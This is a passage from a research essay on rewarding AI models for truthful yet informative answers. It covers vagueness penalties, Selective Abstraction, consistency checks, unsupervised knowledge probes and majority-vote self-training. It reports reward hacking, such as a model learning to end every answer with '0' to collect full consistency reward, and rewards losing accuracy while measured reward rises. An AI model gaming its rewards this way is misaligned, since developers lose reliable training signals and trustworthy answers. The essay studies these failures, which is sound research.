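The reward for support alone more than halved the number of claims, whereas Chen and colleagues' reward for precision alone reduced the total by only about 12% and increased the number of supported claims. The difference makes sense given the two formulas. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of all of them being supported, and one with 20 claims has a 36% chance. Any extra claim that isn't certain therefore lowers the expected all-or-nothing reward, but adding a claim that is more reliable than the rest of the answer raises the expected reward for precision.

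With the DeepSeek model, replacing detail and relevance with the checklist doubled coverage without reducing support. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, combining support and the checklist produced 26% fully supported answers, compared with 41% for support alone and 21% for the original model. The detail term lengthened Qwen3-4B's answers from 16.0 claims to 19.9, but they covered slightly less of the checklist than the original model's answers. Counting true claims is therefore a poor way to measure whether an answer gives the information someone wanted.

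If the checklist includes "states when the bridge opened", the developer still has to decide whether "the nineteenth century" is enough. She could give one point for the century, another for the decade and a third for the year. This would roughly measure the answer's content, with an equal reward for each step.

### Making a claim less specific

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv measure how specific each claim is, and their method can replace "1884" with "the 1880s" instead of deleting it. They call it Selective Abstraction. It edits an answer after the model has written it:

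1. The model splits its answer into separate claims and states its confidence in each.
2. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, ending with no claim at all.
3. It states its confidence in each version, and the method keeps the most specific one above the threshold.
4. The model combines the chosen versions into a new text.

With a threshold of 0.75, the method would keep "the 1880s". Its goal is the one Kalai and colleagues describe, which is to give the most useful answer that is probable enough. It avoids having to choose q or J, because it only has to put the versions of a claim in order. But a fixed threshold can give up a lot of information for very little safety. If the model's confidence in the decade were 0.74, the method would give the century instead and lose 3.32 bits because of a shortfall of 0.01. Such a small change would have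 little effect under a weighted rule.

Goren and colleagues use a numerical measure of information only to evaluate the results. For the claim that Alan Turing was born in London, they take the set of all people in Wikidata, a large public database, and count how many were born there. The information in the claim is then

1 − log(number of people born in London)/log(number of people).

This is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf, rescaled so that a claim true of exactly one person scores 1. Wikidata lists about 12.35 million people, 20,313 of them born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28, about 30% less. Under cont, they would score 0.998 and 0.989, less than 1% apart. As with the date, the choice of measure determines whether the less specific claim scores much lower or almost the same.

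They tested the method with five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 other questions. For each threshold, they calculated the share of claims that lacked support and the share of the original information that remained, then summarized the error rate across the whole range. By this measure, Selective Abstraction did better than deleting doubtful claims by an average of 21% on the biographies and 13% on the other questions. The largest improvement was 36%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on biographies. They also compared it with a stronger alternative, in which the model rewrote each doubtful claim freely instead of producing an ordered series. Selective Abstraction did better by an average of 7% on the biographies and 8% on the other questions, but very slightly worse in one of the ten comparisons.

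Goren and colleagues found that simply telling a model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty did not work as well. At the same level of retained information, error rates were about 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on the other questions. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) tries to train the model to do this instead. If the model's sampled answers about a date differ in the details but agree on something less specific, it learns to give the less specific answer.

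### Letting the user choose the level

People use models for different purposes, so a developer may prefer to let each user set the balance. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B, a fairly small model, to respond to requests for a given level of confidence. They started with the model's own biographies of 500 people and removed the facts in which it had least confidence, one at a time, until the share of correct facts reached the desired level. They then trained the model on the shortened biographies and tested it on 183 other people. The table gives the share of answers that reached the requested level:

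| Method | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Instruction only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Instruction and training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Training helped, but most answers still fell short of the request. Oddly, in the last row, a user who wanted 80% would have succeeded more often by asking for 100%, since an answer that is 100% correct is also at least 80% correct, though she would probably have received fewer facts.

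The instruction also differs slightly from the test. The model is instructed to include facts in which it is, for example, 80% confident, but an answer passes the test only if at least 80% of its facts are correct. Suppose an answer contains ten independent facts, each with exactly an 80% chance of being correct. At least eight will be correct in only 68% of such answers, so even a perfectly calibrated model would fail the test about a third of the time.

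Gong and colleagues describe informativeness in two ways. In their introduction, they count verified facts relative to the length of the answer, but when they define the measure, they count all facts, "whether correct or not". In the second version, false claims have content, as they do for Levi. Both versions give "1884" and "the nineteenth century" the same value. The training examples only delete facts, so the model doesn't learn from them to offer the decade when it is unsure of the year.

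Errors in a model's stated confidence will affect any method that relies on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports average gaps of 0.16 to 0.27 between the confidence that four models stated and how often they were right. A separate measure of confidence, which the researchers had adjusted to fit the models' record, was off by only 0.03 to 0.11. With a gap of 0.2, a model that states 80% confidence in "the 1880s" may be right only 60% of the time, and a threshold of 0.75 would still accept the answer. A reward based on checked answers avoids this problem because it depends on how often the model is right, not on the confidence it states. Goren and colleagues correct for the problem by using a sample of prompts with checked claims to choose the threshold. When the sample was 30% of the prompts, the error rate on the rest was usually close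 to the target. But this correction, like the rewards, works only if the developer can reliably check the model's answers.

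## When does a penalty on vague answers do harm?

A developer can reward truth only if she can find out what is true. Often she can't, because the event is still in the future, like Latif's choice, or because the task is too hard for people to check. She can instead test whether a model's answers are consistent. She can ask one question in several wordings, which should all get the same answer, and ask about both a claim and its negation, which should get opposite answers. If the model answers both that Latif will go to Yale and that he won't, one of those answers is false wherever he goes.

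### Vague answers and tests of agreement

Vague answers pass these tests easily. Suppose a model names one school at random, with the friend's credences as the probabilities. Its answers to two wordings of the question match with probability 0.38² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.12² = 0.29. If it chooses between "Yale or Harvard" and "Stanford or NYU", the probability is 0.68² + 0.32² = 0.56. If it always says "somewhere", the probability is 1. Merging two answers with probabilities a and b adds 2ab to the chance of agreement, so making answers coarser never lowers that chance.

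*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) considers systems that label a claim true, false or unknown. If a claim is true, its negation must be false, but if a claim is unknown, its negation is unknown too. A system that answers "unknown" to everything is therefore consistent in how it labels claims and their negations.

### Why a bonus for content is not enough

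The obvious remedy is to add a bonus for content. A developer who can't determine T, the truth term in Levi's formula αT + (1 − α)cont, might replace it with C, which is 1 if the model gives the same answer every time. In the simplified form of the rule, a steady answer then scores 1 − qM instead of P − qM. These are the scores at q = 0.6:

| Answer, given every time | With truth | With consistency |
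|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| NYU | −0.03 | 0.85 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Somewhere | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With consistency in the formula, "NYU" ties with "Yale" for the highest score, although the friend gives it a probability of only 0.12. The trade-off also disappears, because a model that always gives the same answer is always consistent. Any q above zero therefore favours naming a single school, regardless of which one.

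Another formula would not help. If we replace truth with consistency, a steady answer is worth its content on Hempel's measure and J raised to the power of its content on the J rule. "Yale" and "NYU" tie on both. The rules from Hempel onwards all value an answer differently depending on whether Latif goes to a school it names, but a score for agreement gives it the same value wherever he goes. If we exchanged "Yale" and "NYU" in everything the model said, its answers would agree exactly as well as before.

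Asking many connected questions can expose a false answer, because the model's other answers have to fit with it, but passing such a test does not show that an answer is right. If the model answers "NYU", it should also answer that Latif will live in New York. This will look wrong if he has just signed a lease in New Haven, but only to a developer who knows about the lease. Without some fact of this kind, "NYU" and "New York" fit together as well as "Yale" and "New Haven".

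### Consistency and confidence inside a model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to use consistency to find out what a model knows, as distinct from what it says. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, trains a probe, which is a small formula that turns activations into a probability. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they write one statement that answers yes and another that answers no. The probe gives each statement a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and training tries to minimize the sum of two losses:

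- consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²
- confidence loss = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The consistency loss is zero whenever the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to every statement, which is the numerical equivalent of always saying "unknown". The confidence loss is there to prevent that:

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
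|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues need both terms because 0.5 everywhere would be perfect on the consistency loss alone, and 0 everywhere would be perfect on the confidence loss alone. But the last two rows have the same total, so the loss does not favour the correct answer over the opposite one. It also penalizes the friend's honest credence of 0.38 in "Yale" more than certainty in either direction. That may be acceptable for clear-cut questions about cats, where Burns and colleagues can interpret the confidence loss as requiring each statement to be either true or false, but it is a bad way to score a forecast.

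The method worked fairly well in tests, averaging 71.2% accuracy over ten sets of questions and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment for bias towards particular replies. Probes trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. However, the loss does not determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true". For their evaluation, the researchers chose whichever interpretation gave higher accuracy, which requires an answer key. They also describe how conjunctions could in principle settle this without labels.

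### Other features that pass the same test

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the consistency condition of Burns and colleagues, who had expected few features of a model other than truth to do so. For any such feature, such as whether the question contains the letter z, a probe can output p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 if the question has the feature, and the reverse if it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both losses are zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that any probe can be changed to give any pattern of yes and no answers without changing its loss.

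These theorems show that such probes can exist but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They took film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many of the probes learned to detect which word was there, and their accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the researchers included in the prompt the opinion of Alice, an expert, on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent, which may not be the model's knowledge.

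*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes one source of the problem. Contrast-Consistent Search first removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, which is that one says yes and the other says no, but the next most prominent difference need not be truth. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) likewise notes that any variable with two values should show the consistency that the method searches for.

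A later method adds a stronger condition. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of true-or-false labels that a model finds mutually predictable, meaning that it can infer each label from all the others. Giving every claim the same label would make prediction easy, so they add simple rules of consistency, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be true. These are the accuracies of the models on three tasks:

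| Task | Burns and colleagues' method | Wen and colleagues' method | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The labels supplied for the first two tasks are correct, while those for the third come from human judges and contain mistakes. So a method without labels can recover something close to the truth when truth is the pattern that best organizes the examples for the model. To show where this fails, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun. Their method did no better than chance at identifying the preferred poem, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't include this preference.

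A penalty on scores near 0.5 does harm when the right score is near 0.5. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested a range of label-free methods on a mix of mathematical claims and claims about what is politically desirable. The political claims should have received scores near 0.5, but every method was almost as confident about them as about the mathematical ones. In another test, of whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The paper warns that such failures may stay hidden, because people use these methods where they have no answers to check against.

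### Training a model to agree with itself

Researchers have also rewarded agreement through test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model answers a problem many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, this training drives the model towards whichever answer it already found most probable, even if it is false. If a model starts out saying "Stanford" 40% of the time and "Yale" 38% of the time, it will end up always saying "Stanford".

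Rewarding answers that match the majority can still help at first. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, describes a case in which the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers rarely matched the wrong majority, so most of them correctly earned nothing. The rewards become less accurate when training makes the wrong answers agree. In one run, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 training steps while the measured reward kept rising.

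*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a small model trained on science questions learned to end every answer with "0". Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same for a problem about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned the full reward because all the model's attempts gave the same answer. A bonus for content would not have prevented this, because "0" is not vague. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) suggests that this happens because a change that pushes all answers in the same direction is rewarded on every problem at once, whereas learning to solve one problem is rewarded only on that problem.

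Many proposed repairs slow this process. *RESTRAIN* (2025) gives weight to all of the model's answers instead of only the majority and penalizes attempts with low confidence, much as Burns and colleagues did. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that a bonus for rare answers can keep the correct answer among the model's attempts, but proves that a bonus that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority. The bonus made the model more likely to be right at least once in 32 attempts but less likely to be right in a single attempt. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, and hard questions are where developers most need a substitute for checking.

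The more successful repairs reintroduce a check on whether answers are true. *Checking the Checkers* reports that using a formal proof checker on the majority answer worked about as well as rewarding answers known to be correct. Supplying correct labels for a fifth of the problems also prevented collapse, if researchers chose the problems carefully rather than at random. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of majority votes and tries to explain when they can replace verification, but it acknowledges that the question of when label-free training works "remains unsettled".

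Another way to do without an answer key is to compare the reports of several people or models. Peer prediction pays each participant according to how well her report predicts someone else's. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) discusses payments based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one report reduces uncertainty about another. Such payments remove the reward for always answering "0", because a report that never changes carries no information. But if all the participants agreed to say "Yale" when they meant "NYU" and vice versa, the mutual information would stay the same. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models and proves that, under certain assumptions, honest answers are approximately an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain much by being the only one to change. Honesty may not be the only equilibrium,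 though, and *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that equilibria in which nobody reports anything useful can pay at least as much.

### Setting the weight too high

Even a developer who can check the truth can do harm by weighting content too heavily. Suppose that a model knows nothing about Latif and gives each school a probability of 0.25. On Levi's rule, naming a school at random has an expected value of 0.25α + 0.75(1 − α), while "somewhere" is worth α:

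| Weight on truth, α | q | Random school | Somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

In the last row, the model should guess, although it will be wrong three times out of four, because even a wrong guess scores 0.45, more than the true answer "somewhere". Levi caps q at 1, which is exactly the point where guessing at random starts to score better than answering "somewhere".

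Dorst and Mandelkern set no upper limit on J, but we can find one in the same way. With four equally probable schools, excluding one at random scores better than excluding none if 0.75 × J^0.25 is greater than 1, that is, when J is above 3.16. As the number of cells grows, this limit falls towards e (about 2.72) without reaching it. On Skipper's version of the rule, the limit is exactly e for any number of cells. Keeping J at or below e therefore removes the reward for random guessing under both rules.

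The cap can also exclude reasonable guesses. It excludes the friend's guess of "Yale" under Levi's rule and the J rule, but not under Skipper's.

The cap also gives little protection when the model's probabilities are nearly equal. If Yale has a probability of 0.28 and the other three schools have 0.24 each, Levi's rule at q = 1 selects "Yale", which will be wrong 72% of the time. The model would keep all four schools if q were 0.96 or lower. A developer who wants to discourage such weak guesses has to set q somewhat below the cap, and Levi's argument for the cap does not establish how far below.

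### Precision about something else

A penalty on vagueness can also do harm if the developer divides the question badly. *More accurate models can be worse*, a blog post about machine learning, gives the example of a hungry tourist whose map has been replaced by a thick book listing where every resident of the city lives. The book contains more information than the map, but it doesn't help him find somewhere to eat.

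Suppose someone asks where Latif will go, but the developer's list of cells also distinguishes the day of the week on which he will travel. There are now 4 × 7 = 28 cells. The model has seen a plane ticket and is 98% sure that he will travel on a Tuesday, whichever school he chooses. "He will travel on a Tuesday" leaves open 4 of the 28 cells, so it has a content of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for "Yale". With each cell given equal weight and q at 0.6, the scores are:

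| Answer | P | M | P − 0.6M |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a Tuesday | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford, on a Tuesday | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The highest-scoring answer does not help answer the question. The extra cells also remove the reason to exclude NYU. With four cells, excluding NYU reduced M by 0.25, but once the answer includes "Tuesday", excluding NYU reduces M by only 0.04. Even at q = 1, that is too little to make up for the lost probability of about 0.12. So the same penalty on vagueness that produced "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" now produces an answer that specifies the travel day but does not narrow down the school.

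As with "Yale, and it is cold in London", the remedy is to measure content relative to the question the person asked, so that "on a Tuesday" has a content of 0. To do this, the developer has to merge the cells that differ only in the day. Changing the weights of the 28 cells is not enough, because if each school still has a total M of 0.25, divided equally among the days, "on a Tuesday" still appears to rule out six sevenths of the possibilities.

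This assumes that she knows what the person wants to learn, and the wording of a question doesn't always reveal it. Dorst and Mandelkern note that the question people are addressing often depends on the goals of the inquiry as well as on what was explicitly asked. Someone who asks where Latif will go may be planning to meet his flight. In a second story from *More accurate models can be worse*, a person locked in a room trades away the book of residents and then learns that it contained the password. A score that gives no credit for anything outside the question would discourage a model from providing such a fact. In the discussion below the post, one reader suggests judging a model by the questions its user asks, weighted by each answer's value to the user, but admits that nobody could optimize this measure directly.

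### Not knowing and not telling

A single weight on content also gives the same score to two kinds of vague answer. Suppose one model has no information about Latif and gives each school a probability of 0.25. Another has evidence that he paid a deposit to Yale, and gives Yale 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. If both answer "somewhere", both score 1 − q. No other answer would have given the uninformed model a higher expected score at any q below 1. But at q = 0.6, the informed model's expected score would have been 0.82 for "Yale", which is 0.42 higher than the 0.40 it gets for "somewhere".

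Levi's rule therefore gives the informed model some reason to be specific, but that may not be enough, because raters in its training may also have punished every error and so made vague answers more rewarding. If this extra reward for "somewhere" is worth 0.80, the developer has to make "Yale" score more than 0.80 above "somewhere" on Levi's rule. The difference for the informed model is 0.75q − 0.03, so q would have to be above about 1.11. Any q that high also makes the uninformed model do better by naming a school at random, so no single q can offset the extra reward for vagueness in the informed model without teaching the uninformed one to guess.

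Asking for probabilities instead of a bare claim avoids this problem. The Brier score, on which honest credences have the lowest expected loss, gives the two models different incentives without any weight on content:

| Report | Expected loss, uninformed model | Expected loss, informed model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for each school | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.97 for Yale, 0.01 for each of the others | 1.44 | 0.06 |

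If the uninformed model answers as if it had the information, its expected loss nearly doubles. The informed model also incurs a far larger loss than necessary if it gives the answer suited to the uninformed model.

But a developer who sees only a report of 0.25 for each school still can't tell which model produced it. The score rewards the informed model for reporting its information, but a large enough reward for evasion elsewhere in its training could outweigh that too. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding* addresses a similar problem with the label "unknown", which is correct if the premises don't determine whether a claim is true, but a failure if they do and the system hasn't worked it out. Its method checks "unknown" answers with further questions and tries to replace only the failures. Telling the two apart is easier in a logic puzzle, where the premises contain everything relevant,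 than in a question about Latif.

The developer might instead look for the missing knowledge in the model's activations, as Burns and colleagues did, but she would need some correct answers to confirm that she had found knowledge and not Alice's opinion. She could not replace those answers with a measure of the model's uncertainty. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect uncertainty failed to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, while probes trained on correctness labels succeeded, because models can be confidently wrong. The Brier score also depends on the truth, since it rewards a model for reporting its probabilities honestly only if someone eventually finds out where Latif went.
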